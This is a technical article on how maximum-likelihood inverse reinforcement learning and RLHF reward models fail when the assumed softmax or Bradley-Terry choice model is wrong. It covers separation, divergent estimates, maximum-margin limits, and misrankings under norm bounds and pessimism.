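# How maximum-likelihood reward learning fails when the model of human choice is wrong

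## What do maximum-likelihood IRL and RLHF assume about how people choose?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers what a person wants from what they do. The algorithm produces a reward function, which gives every available action a number, higher for better. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from demonstrations, which are records of an expert carrying out a task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in training chatbots, infers it from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options. In both cases, a second algorithm then searches for behaviour that earns a high reward.

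People don't choose with perfect consistency. A driver sometimes takes the slower road, and an annotator who likes short answers sometimes ticks the long one. Both methods therefore need a formula for how likely a person with given rewards is to make each choice. The usual practice is to assume a formula and find the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE). If the formula misdescribes how people choose, the estimate can be wrong however much data there is.

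### The softmax model

The simplest setting is a bandit, a decision problem with a single state. Each available action is an arm, and arm $a$ has reward $r_a$. A policy is a rule for choosing, which gives each arm a probability. Under the softmax model, also called the Boltzmann model, a person picks arm $a$ with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(r_a/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(r_b/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a noise scale. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero the person always takes the best arm, and as it grows the choice becomes a coin toss. In between, mistakes are common when two arms are close in reward and rare when they are far apart.

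A Markov decision process (MDP) is like a bandit, except that an action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$ and also moves the system, perhaps at random, to a new state $s'$. The aim is a high total reward over time, with each reward discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The softmax formula still applies, with $r_a$ replaced by the value $Q(s,a)$, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards to come. A bandit has no later rewards, so value equals reward. A chatbot answering a single prompt is close to a bandit, with the prompt as the situation and each possible response as an arm.

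Economists and computer scientists derived the softmax formula from different assumptions, and Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two derivations in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the economists' account, people choose optimally, but each option also carries a private bonus or penalty that an observer cannot see. If these shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choices look like softmax to the observer. In the machine-learning account, people randomise on purpose, as if they earned extra reward for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable their policy is. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts, with matching scales, give the same values, policy and distribution of observed behaviour, so no one can distinguish them from demonstrations alone.

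Each account builds the softmax shape into its premises, so their agreement is weaker support than it may seem. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive but defend it on computational grounds, because normally distributed shocks, an equally natural choice, give no closed-form formula for the probabilities.

### The two-option case

Set $\tau = 1$, offer only the arms $i$ and $j$, and divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $\exp(r_i)$. What remains is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model:

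$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\exp(r_i)}{\exp(r_i)+\exp(r_j)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_i-r_j))} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Here $i \succ j$ means the person prefers $i$ to $j$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the rewards are equal.

The model is much older than machine learning. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in a study of chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available.

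A link function turns a reward difference into a probability of being preferred, and the logistic function is one option. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, write the general case as $\Phi(r_i - r_j)$, where $\Phi$ never decreases and $\Phi(x)+\Phi(-x)=1$. Replacing the logistic function with the cumulative normal curve gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and Hamilton and colleagues note that in practice the two usually give very similar fits. Other links differ far more, such as that of a greedy evaluator, who always picks the option with the higher reward. That link jumps from 0 to 1 where the reward difference is zero.

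BTL also predicts that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, which data could contradict. If a person prefers A to B 75% of the time (odds of three to one) and B to C 75% of the time, then under BTL they must prefer A to C with odds of nine to one, or 90% of the time. If they instead pick A over C 99% of the time, no assignment of rewards to A, B and C can reproduce all three percentages.

### From choices to rewards

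Suppose an expert makes $n$ choices in a bandit and takes arm $a$ on $n_a$ of them. With $\tau = 1$, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

$$\ell_{\text{demo}}(r) = \sum_a n_a \log P(a) = \sum_a n_a r_a - n\log\sum_b \exp(r_b).$$

For comparisons, let $w_k$ be the winner and $l_k$ the loser of the $k$-th pair. Then

$$\ell_{\text{comp}}(r) = \sum_k \log \sigma(r_{w_k} - r_{l_k}).$$

A small example shows the second formula at work. An annotator compares arms A and B 100 times and prefers A on 75 of them. Write $d = r_A - r_B$. The log-likelihood is $75\log\sigma(d) + 25\log\sigma(-d)$, and its slope is $75 - 100\,\sigma(d)$. The slope is zero where $\sigma(d) = 0.75$, so

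$$\hat d = \log\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \log 3 \approx 1.10.$$

The standard error of the estimated reward difference is about 0.23 with 100 comparisons and about 0.023 with 10,000. If the annotator follows BTL with a reward difference of log 3, the estimate converges to that value as comparisons accumulate. An expert who takes A in 75 of 100 free choices between the same arms gives the same likelihood, and therefore the same estimate, as an annotator who prefers A in 75 of 100 comparisons.

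Modern RLHF began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. They added up the predicted reward over each clip, put the two sums into the BTL formula and trained a neural network to maximise the likelihood of people's choices. Current systems still use this approach. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of tuning chatbot characters in production, describes Bradley-Terry reward models built from a 70-billion-parameter language model, whose scores guide the reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the Bradley-Terry loss as the most common objective for reward models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the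 separate reward model but keeps the logistic loss.

Few people who use the formula regard it as a psychological finding. Another recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and the Bradley-Terry model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". The book attributes the model's usefulness to its simple loss.

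### What the data cannot fix

Even when the choice model is exactly right, people's choices don't fully determine the rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every arm doesn't change the differences between rewards, so it doesn't change the choice probabilities either. Christiano and colleagues resolved this ambiguity by shifting the learned rewards to average zero. In a bandit, the added constant doesn't matter because it never changes which arm is best.

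Choices determine only the ratio $d/\tau$ of the reward difference to the noise, so they don't fix the scale of the rewards. For the annotator who picks A 75% of the time, the reward difference is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ if $\tau = 1$ and $2\log 3 \approx 2.20$ if $\tau = 2$. BTL sets $\tau = 1$, so the learned rewards are in units of the annotator's own noise. Two annotators who care equally about the difference between A and B can therefore get different fitted rewards. If a careful one picks A 90% of the time and a hasty one 75%, the fitted differences are 2.20 and 1.10.

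The ambiguity is greater in an MDP. Rawat and Rust show that, for any function $h$ of the state, adding the discounted expected value of $h$ in the next state to the reward and subtracting its value in the current state leaves behaviour unchanged. Demonstrations in one environment therefore cannot distinguish the new reward from the old, although the two can lead to different behaviour if the environment changes.

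### Two nested problems

For a bandit, maximising the likelihood takes one ordinary optimisation. An MDP is harder because the probability of today's action depends on $Q$, and $Q$ depends on the rewards and on everything the person will do later. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, set out maximum-likelihood IRL as one problem inside another:

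$$\max_\theta \; \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The first sum runs over the expert's recorded steps and is averaged if there are several recordings. $\theta$ is the set of adjustable reward parameters, and $H$ is the entropy.

The inner problem holds the reward fixed and finds the softmax policy that goes with it. One way is to start from any guess for $Q$ and apply the update

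$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a')\Big]$$

until the numbers settle. They always do, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The policy then follows from the softmax formula.

The outer problem adjusts the reward. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) solved this problem for rewards that are weighted sums of features, and tested their method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The features included miles of interstate, miles of local road and the number of hard left turns. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each feature's weight is the expert's average count minus the count expected under the current softmax policy. If real drivers cover more interstate miles than the simulated ones, the algorithm raises the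 weight on interstate miles and solves the inner problem again with the new reward, repeating until the counts match.

The economist John Rust devised the same two-loop scheme in the late 1980s. It takes a lot of computing time because it solves the inner problem again for every trial reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes newer methods that alternate a single policy update with a single reward update. These reduce computing time but keep the same behavioural assumption. The loop stops when the softmax policy fits the record as well as it can, whether or not a softmax chooser produced the record.

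### A wrong reward class and a wrong choice model

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed choice model and the process that produced the choices, and more data does not remove it. Theorems about reward learning usually assume realizability, which means that some parameter in the permitted set reproduces the true choice probabilities. They then bound the learned policy's suboptimality, which is the true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one. For example, in a bandit with true rewards 1 and 0, a policy that takes the worse arm a quarter of the time has a suboptimality of 0.25. Kim and colleagues warn that such guarantees may fail when real preferences do not match the assumed model.

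An estimate can be wrong because the true reward lies outside the reward class, the set of reward functions being considered. For example, taxi drivers may avoid a street because of its potholes when no feature records potholes. No weights on the existing features can express that, so the fix is better features or a more flexible function, such as a neural network. The estimate can also be wrong when the reward class contains the true reward but people turn rewards into choices by a different rule from the one the model assumes. Most of the failures that matter here are of this second kind, and a richer reward class doesn't fix them and can even hide them.

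In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes connect two places. At the first junction, one road leads to routes 1 and 2 and the other to route 3. Ziebart's model applies softmax to whole routes, so each has probability one third. An older model, from Bayesian IRL, applies softmax at each junction to the value of the best route along each road. The two roads tie, so route 3 has probability one half.

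Suppose that drivers use the three routes equally often, and that an analyst fits the junction-by-junction model with a free reward for each route. Two thirds of the drivers take the first road, so the analyst estimates that routes 1 and 2 each have a reward log 2 (about 0.69) higher than route 3. This difference does not exist, even though the model fits perfectly and realizability in the sense above holds. Data from more drivers would only narrow the error bars around the false estimate. In the taxi data, predicted routes overlapped with real ones over 78.8% of the distance under the whole-route model and 77.3% under the junction model, so the choice between two versions of softmax may barely affect predictive accuracy.

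The same thing happens with comparisons. In their final algorithm, Christiano and colleagues modified the BTL formula by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people still make some errors even when the difference in reward is extreme. Under that assumption, the 75% annotator satisfies $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(d) = 0.75$, which gives $d = \log 3.5 \approx 1.25$ instead of 1.10. Both models reproduce the 75% exactly, so these 100 answers give no reason to prefer either.

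If the rewards of two arms can take any finite value, BTL can match any preference rate strictly between 0 and 100%, whatever rule the annotator follows. It cannot match a rate of 100%, because the logistic function is below 1 for every finite difference in reward. A greedy evaluator produces a 100% rate, and so did the synthetic annotator in some of the 2017 experiments, because it always chose the clip with the higher true reward unless the two were tied.

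## When does the maximum-likelihood reward grow without limit?

Take a bandit with two arms and an expert who always picks arm 1. Write $d = r_1 - r_2$ for the reward difference. After $n$ choices the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(d) = n\log\sigma(d) = -n\log\left(1+e^{-d}\right),$$

and its slope, $n\,\sigma(-d)$, is positive for every finite $d$. Whatever difference an analyst proposes, a larger one fits the record better. The log-likelihood climbs towards zero without reaching it, so no finite MLE exists.

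The fitted difference is finite at any rate $p$ below 100%, where it equals $\log(p/(1-p))$, as in the earlier 75% example.

| Rate at which the expert picks arm 1 | Fitted difference |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 |
| 100% | infinite |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 2.3, the logarithm of 10, to the estimated reward difference. With one mistake in 1,000 choices, the estimate is 6.91, and with no mistakes it is infinite. The size of the true difference does not affect this, because an expert who always takes the better arm makes the same choices whether they value the arms at 1.00 and 0.99 or at 1,000 and 0.

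Software still reports a number, because it stops after finitely many steps. Gradient ascent moves $d$ uphill in proportion to the slope. With a step size of 1 on the average log-likelihood, each step adds $\sigma(-d)$ to $d$. If we treat the step count $t$ as continuous and start from $d = 0$, then

$$d'(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{d}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{d} + d = t + 1.$$

For large $t$ the exponential dominates and $d \approx \log t$, so the fitted difference depends only on how long the optimiser ran. It is about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 13.8 after a million. The value at 1,000 steps matches the table entry for an expert who errs once in 1,000 choices, although this expert never errs.

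A greedy evaluator has the same effect on the BTL model. Suppose an annotator compares two chatbot answers worth 0.6 and 0.5 to her, and picks the better one every time. The likelihood is the same as for the expert's choices, so the formulas above still apply. Kim and colleagues point out that the parameters matching such an evaluator lie at plus or minus infinity. These parameters fall outside any bounded parameter set, so realizability fails even though the annotator makes no mistakes.

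### Who has beaten whom

With more than two arms, some reward differences can diverge while others stay finite. Whether any diverge depends on the graph that has an arrow from arm $i$ to arm $j$ whenever $i$ has beaten $j$ at least once. A finite MLE exists exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that the arrows lead from every arm to every other, perhaps through arms in between. Equivalently, however the arms are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit the condition to Zermelo's work on chess and to the mathematician Lester Ford, who proved it in 1957. Ford worked with the exponentials of the rewards, but Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, confirm that the condition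 also holds for the rewards themselves, once one fixes the arbitrary constant.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that arms in group A have been compared with arms in group B and have never lost. Adding a positive constant $c$ to every reward in A leaves the probabilities of comparisons within each group unchanged and makes every win of A over B more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising as $c$ grows. If the two groups have never been compared, the likelihood does not depend on $c$, and the data contain no information about which group is better.

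The condition is also sufficient. In a strongly connected graph of $K$ arms, some path of at most $K-1$ arrows leads from the arm with the lowest fitted reward to the arm with the highest. If these rewards differ by $R$, the reward rises by at least $R/(K-1)$ along at least one arrow. That arrow records a win by the lower-rated arm, and the log-likelihood of that win is at most $\log\sigma(-R/(K-1))$. This bound falls without limit as $R$ grows, so very large gaps between rewards fit badly and the best fit is finite.

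Separation is a pattern in the data that lets the likelihood rise forever as some reward differences grow. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, take over two versions of it from the theory of logistic regression. Under complete separation, some assignment of rewards puts the winner strictly above the loser in every comparison. Under quasi-complete separation, the best that any assignment can do is to put the winner strictly above the loser in some comparisons and level with the loser in the rest. Where neither holds, the data overlap and the MLE is finite. Suppose an annotator compares each pair of three arms four times:

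| | Arm 1 v arm 2 | Arm 1 v arm 3 | Arm 2 v arm 3 | Fitted $r_1 - r_2$ | Fitted $r_2 - r_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | 4–0 | 4–0 | 4–0 | infinite | infinite |
| Quasi-complete separation | 3–1 | 4–0 | 4–0 | 1.10 | infinite |
| Overlap | 3–1 | 4–0 | 3–1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

Under quasi-complete separation, arms 1 and 2 have each beaten the other, so the difference between their rewards settles at log 3. Arm 3 has no wins, so its reward falls without limit. In the last row, a single win for arm 3 over arm 2 creates a cycle in which 1 has beaten 3, 3 has beaten 2, and 2 has beaten 1. Every difference in reward is then finite, even between arms 1 and 3, although arm 3 never beat arm 1.

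One winless or undefeated arm is enough to leave the model with no maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE), however many comparisons the other arms have. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives the example of the 2008 National Football League season, in which each of the 32 teams played only 13 of the others and the Detroit Lions won no games. Changing the link function to the cumulative normal curve doesn't help, because that curve also stays below 1 at every finite difference in reward. Yan notes that the resulting Thurstone model also has no MLE when the strong connection condition fails.

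An analyst can check for separation before fitting the model. Butler and Whelan's procedure searches for paths between each pair of arms. If paths run both ways, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a path runs only from $i$ to $j$, the fitted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is 1. If no path runs either way, the fitted probability is arbitrary. The procedure's computing time grows with the cube of the number of arms. Without such a check, the usual sign of separation is that the fitting routine hits its iteration limit.

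### Experts on the boundary

For demonstrations, the condition is about averages. Suppose that each reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_a = \theta\cdot\phi(a)$, where $\phi(a)$ lists the features of arm $a$ and $\theta$ the weights. Let $\bar\phi$ be the average of the features over the expert's $n$ choices. The softmax log-likelihood per choice is then

$$\frac{\ell(\theta)}{n} = \theta\cdot\bar\phi - \log\sum_b \exp(\theta\cdot\phi(b)).$$

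Statisticians call a model of this form an exponential family. It has a finite MLE if and only if $\bar\phi$ lies in the relative interior of the convex hull of the vectors $\phi(b)$, which is the set of all feature averages that some policy could produce. The relative interior is the set without its edge, even when the set is flat. For a line segment in a plane, it is the segment without its endpoints. Fienberg, Rinaldo and Zhou (2009), in *On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families*, state this condition for a finite MLE as a well-known result for a single observation. *Maximum likelihood estimation for discrete exponential families and random graphs* (2019) includes a proof for the average of several observations, which is the version that IRL needs.

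Suppose drivers choose among three routes with 0, 5 and 10 miles of interstate, and interstate miles are the only feature. Policies can produce any average mileage from 0 to 10. If the drivers average 9 miles, the fitted weight is 0.34 per mile, and if they average 9.9, it is 0.79. If every driver takes the 10-mile route, the average is the maximum possible and the fitted weight is infinite.

Drivers who always take the 5-mile route are just as consistent, but their average distance is in the middle of the range, so the fitted weight is zero and the model predicts that they use all three routes equally. Consistency alone isn't enough to make the fit diverge, because it diverges only when behaviour is at an extreme of the range of feature values.

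An optimal expert is at such an extreme. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) writes the expected total reward of a policy as the true weights multiplied by the policy's expected features. A linear function on a convex set reaches its maximum only on the boundary, unless it is constant over the whole set. So if the true reward is a weighted sum of the model's features, and not all policies are equally good, an optimal expert's expected features lie on the boundary. If the observed average features equal those expected features, no finite weights fit them.

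The argument carries over to an MDP, where the relevant averages are expected discounted feature totals. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the softmax policy by finding the most random policy whose feature totals equal the expert's. The reward weights are the multipliers that enforce this equality. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) contains a similar derivation for linear rewards. A softmax policy with finite rewards takes every action with positive probability. If every state is reachable, this keeps its feature totals off the boundary of the achievable set, so no finite multipliers can enforce equality when the expert's totals lie on that boundary.

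Unlimited growth is easiest to see when the model has a separate reward for every state and action. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a formula for the rewards that make an expert optimal when randomness earns a bonus. If the bonus is entropy, the formula contains $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. This term is minus infinity for an action the expert never takes. In a bandit where each arm's reward can take any value, the maximum-likelihood reward is finite only if every arm is chosen at least once in the data.

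A missing feature can hide this failure. In one of Haug and colleagues' examples, an agent moves left or right along a row of five cells. The true reward rises from left to right, so the best policy is to go to the right-hand end and alternate between the last two cells. The learner has only one feature, which records visits to the central cell. The optimal expert crosses that cell when it starts on the left, so it visits the cell more often than a policy that avoids it wherever possible, but less often than a policy that keeps returning to it. The expert's average therefore lies strictly inside the achievable range, and a finite weight fits it. Because that weight does not indicate whether right is better than left, a finite fit does not prove that the reward model is sound.

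### Too few comparisons, or a greedy evaluator

Separation can arise even when the BTL model is exactly right. If an annotator compares a pair only once, one option has won every comparison, so the fitted reward difference from that comparison alone is infinite. With more comparisons of the same pair, it becomes more likely that each option wins at least once, which makes the estimate finite. The table shows how often all the comparisons of a pair go the same way.

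| Comparisons of the pair | BTL, true difference 1 | BTL, true difference 5 | Greedy evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 94% | 100% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 51% | 100% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 100% |

Under BTL, more data eventually makes the estimate finite, but this takes many comparisons if the true difference $d$ is large. Upsets become rarer in proportion to $e^{-d}$, so each extra unit of $d$ multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7. With a greedy evaluator, the estimate stays infinite no matter how much data there is.

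An analyst may be unable to tell whether an annotator chooses greedily or follows BTL. Suppose an annotator prefers the same answer in all 100 comparisons of a pair. A greedy annotator would always do this, but one who follows BTL would also do it with at least 5% probability if the true reward difference exceeds about 3.5. Repeated comparisons of a pair with close rewards are more informative, because an annotator who follows BTL would often reverse their choice and a greedy one never would.

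With many arms, it also matters which arms are compared. Assuming BTL holds, Bong and Rinaldo give a condition under which Ford's requirement will probably be met. The condition uses the Fisher information, which measures how much the comparisons reveal about the rewards and is low where comparisons are few or their outcomes nearly certain. If the information in the worst-measured direction is at least $2\log K/n$ for $K$ arms and $n$ comparisons, the chance of separation is at most $2/\sqrt{K}$, which is 20% for 100 arms and 2% for 10,000.

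Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show that uneven coverage can do harm even with only three arms. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the annotator follows BTL exactly. The data set compares arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times, and arm 1 with arm 3 once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the difference between arms 1 and 2. The single comparison makes the estimated difference between arms 1 and 3 plus or minus infinity, depending on which arm wins. If arm 3 wins, which happens with probability $1-\sigma(1) \approx 0.27$, its fitted reward is infinitely higher than arm 1's. A policy that maximises the fitted reward then chooses arm 3, whose true reward is 0, over arm 1, whose true reward is 1.

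A million more comparisons between arms 1 and 2 would leave the 27% chance unchanged, but more comparisons between arms 1 and 3 would lower it immediately. If those two arms are compared twice, arm 3 wins both times only 7% of the time. If they are compared five times, it wins every comparison about once in 700 tries.

This doesn't contradict the standard theorem, which Zhu and colleagues also state, that the MLE converges to the truth under BTL. The theorem fixes how often each pair comes up and then lets the number of comparisons grow, so every pair that matters eventually comes up many times. The guarantee doesn't hold if the frequencies can change as the data set grows. For any number of comparisons $n$ above 500, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-arm problem in which one pair comes up with probability $1/n$ per comparison. With probability at least 0.09, the fitted model's expected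 loss on new comparisons exceeds the true model's by an arbitrarily large amount. The 0.09 comes from the case where the rare pair appears exactly once and the worse arm wins. The pair appears once with probability of about 0.37, and the worse arm then wins with probability 0.27, so the combined probability is just under 0.10.

Zhu and colleagues use the example to illustrate reward modelling for chatbots, where there can be about as many parameters as comparisons and some kinds of response appear rarely. They connect it to the observation that reward models tend to get worse on held-out data after one pass through the training set. The analogy is imperfect because a neural network shares parameters across responses, so data about one answer inform its estimates for others, whereas in the three-arm problem data about arm 2 don't help estimate the reward of arm 3. But separation can still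 occur when parameters are shared. A model flexible enough to score the winner above the loser in every training pair can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all the differences.

### What an infinite fit can still get right

An infinite estimate can rank the arms correctly. In the two-arm example, the fitted difference tends to plus infinity, so arm 1, the better arm, ranks first. A policy that takes the arm with the highest fitted reward has zero suboptimality at every step after the start.

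A theorem about logistic regression describes what happens with more arms or with features. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, study data that some set of weights classifies without error. For comparisons, this means weights under which every winner has a higher reward than the loser, so it is complete separation again. They prove that with a small enough step size the weights after $t$ steps are

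$$\theta(t) = \hat\theta\log t + \rho(t),$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\log\log t$ and for almost all data sets stays bounded. The vector $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-margin solution, the smallest set of weights that puts every winner at least 1 above the loser. The length of the weight vector diverges, as in the two-arm case, but its direction converges. As *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses, with separable data the direction is the meaningful quantity.

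Consider a greedy evaluator who compares every pair of three arms worth 1, 0.9 and 0. The maximum-margin rewards are 1, 0 and −1, so the fitted order is right but the spacing is wrong. The true gaps are 0.1 and 0.9, while the fitted gaps approach equality. This doesn't affect a policy that simply takes the top arm, but it matters in an MDP, where an action may lead to one of several outcomes at random. Getting the middle outcome for certain is truly worth 0.9, and an even gamble between the best and the worst is worth 0.5, but both are worth 0 under the maximum-margin rewards. The growing scale also matters in RLHF, where training weighs the reward against a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

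In IRL, too, the fit can be informative even when it grows without limit. Fienberg and colleagues show that when the MLE doesn't exist, the directions in which the likelihood can rise forever form the normal cone at the observed average, which is the set of weight vectors for which that average is the best achievable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the same cone to describe the feasible reward set, which contains all rewards under which the expert is optimal. With perfect demonstrations, the fit therefore diverges towards rewards that justify the expert's behaviour. Rewards in the interior of the cone single out that behaviour as precisely as the features allow. Some rewards on its edge also make other policies optimal. At the extreme, a constant reward makes every policy optimal.

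The ranking is reliable only for pairs that the annotator compared. Suppose four arms have true rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a greedy annotator compares arm 1 with arm 4, arm 2 with arm 3, and arm 3 with arm 4. The maximum-margin rewards are 0, 1, 0 and −1. Arm 2 ranks first because it beat arm 3, which beat arm 4, while arm 1 beat only arm 4. The fit agrees with every observed comparison, yet it prefers arm 2 to arm 1, the best arm, by a margin that grows without limit. No method could learn the order of arms 1 and 2 from these three results, since neither arm lost, but a modest, finite difference would at least have indicated some uncertainty.

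Training also approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss shrinks like $1/t$, but the error in the direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$ for almost all data sets. After a million steps, $1/\log t$ is still about 0.07. The limiting direction also depends on the algorithm, and they note that Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts its step sizes, can converge to a different one. In practice, engineers usually stop training early, cap the size of the rewards or smooth the data, so the reward they use may be far from the maximum-margin solution.

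## Does bounding the reward repair the estimate?

An analyst can keep reward estimates finite by bounding them in advance, and many theorems about reward learning assume such a bound. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) considers only reward parameters that sum to zero and have a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of at most $B$. A finite MLE then always exists, but Kim and colleagues show that the bounded estimate can rank the wrong arm first even when every label is correct.

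### An example with three arms

A greedy evaluator prefers arm 3 to arm 2 and arm 2 to arm 1. She compares arms 1 and 2 often, arms 2 and 3 rarely, and arms 1 and 3 never. Write $s_{12}$ and $s_{23}$ for the shares of the two pairs in the data. The bounded MLE maximises

$$s_{12}\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)+s_{23}\log\sigma(r_3-r_2)\quad\text{with}\quad r_1+r_2+r_3=0,\;\; r_1^2+r_2^2+r_3^2\le B^2.$$

Without the bound, the rewards would grow without limit in the maximum-margin direction, $(-1, 0, 1)$, which has the arms in the right order. With $B = 1$ and 99% of the comparisons between arms 1 and 2, the solution is about $(-0.72,\ 0.69,\ 0.02)$, so a policy that picks the arm with the highest fitted reward chooses arm 2. The fitted model gives arm 3 a 34% chance of beating arm 2, although arm 3 has won every comparison between them.

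The bound causes this mistake by creating a trade-off. A wider gap between arms 1 and 2 makes 99 of every 100 labels more probable, but the widest gap the bound allows, $\sqrt2$, requires arm 3 to sit halfway between the other two. The evenly spaced rewards $(-0.71,\ 0,\ 0.71)$ agree with every label, but their log-likelihood is −40.1 per 100 comparisons, compared with −22.6 for the fit that puts arms 2 and 3 in the wrong order.

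More data in the same proportions would not change the estimate, which depends only on those proportions. The error therefore comes from the misspecified choice model. If the evaluator followed BTL with rewards inside the bound, the estimate would converge to those rewards, however uneven the proportions were.

Kim and colleagues prove that arm 2 ranks first at $B = 1$ whenever the ratio $s_{12}/s_{23}$ exceeds $2e^3$, which is about 40. That condition is sufficient but far from necessary, and their own equations give the exact ratio. Subtracting the first-order condition for $r_3$ from the one for $r_2$ leaves

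$$s_{12}\,\sigma(r_1-r_2)-2s_{23}\,\sigma(r_2-r_3)=2\mu\,(r_2-r_3),$$

where $\mu \ge 0$ is the multiplier on the norm bound. The ranking switches where $r_2 = r_3$. There the right-hand side is zero and $\sigma(r_2-r_3)$ is one half, so $s_{12}\,\sigma(r_1-r_2)=s_{23}$. Rewards that add up to zero with $r_2=r_3$ have the form $(-2x, x, x)$. Their norm is $x\sqrt6$, which must equal $B$, so $r_2-r_1=3x=B\sqrt{1.5}$. The switching ratio is therefore

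$$\frac{s_{12}}{s_{23}}=1+\exp\left(B\sqrt{1.5}\right).$$

At $B=1$ this is about 4.4, so arm 2 already wins when arms 1 and 2 supply 82% of the comparisons.

| Norm bound $B$ | Highest preference rate the model can fit | Switching ratio | Data needed for the same error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 94% | 12.6 | 3.5 times |
| 3 | 98.6% | 40 | 19 times |
| 5 | 99.9% | 458 | 875 times |

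A looser bound on the reward repairs the estimate in this instance. With 99 comparisons to 1, any $B$ above about 3.7 puts arm 3 first. But raising $B$ also increases the error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for the MLE under BTL, from which the last column follows. In a bandit, this error bound is proportional to $2+e^{B}+e^{-B}$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. Raising $B$ from 1 to 5 makes the error bound about 30 times larger, and offsetting that increase takes about 875 times as much data.

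No finite bound $B$ is right for a greedy evaluator. Whatever value the analyst picks, some uneven set of comparisons still produces the wrong ranking.

### Pessimism makes it worse

Pessimistic MLE picks the policy with the best worst-case reward within a confidence set around the MLE. In a bandit, this roughly means subtracting a penalty from each arm's fitted reward, with a larger penalty for arms that appear in fewer comparisons. This guards against arms that look good only because there is little data on them.

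In the three-arm example, the best arm is the one with little data. Kim and colleagues compute the penalties from the covariance matrix of the comparisons, after adding a small constant to its diagonal. With the 99-to-1 data and the constant of 0.1 used in their simulations, the penalty is 2.24 times the width of the confidence set for arm 2 and 3.02 times the width for arm 3. Arm 2 was already ahead by 0.67, and pessimism widens its lead because arm 3 has the larger penalty.

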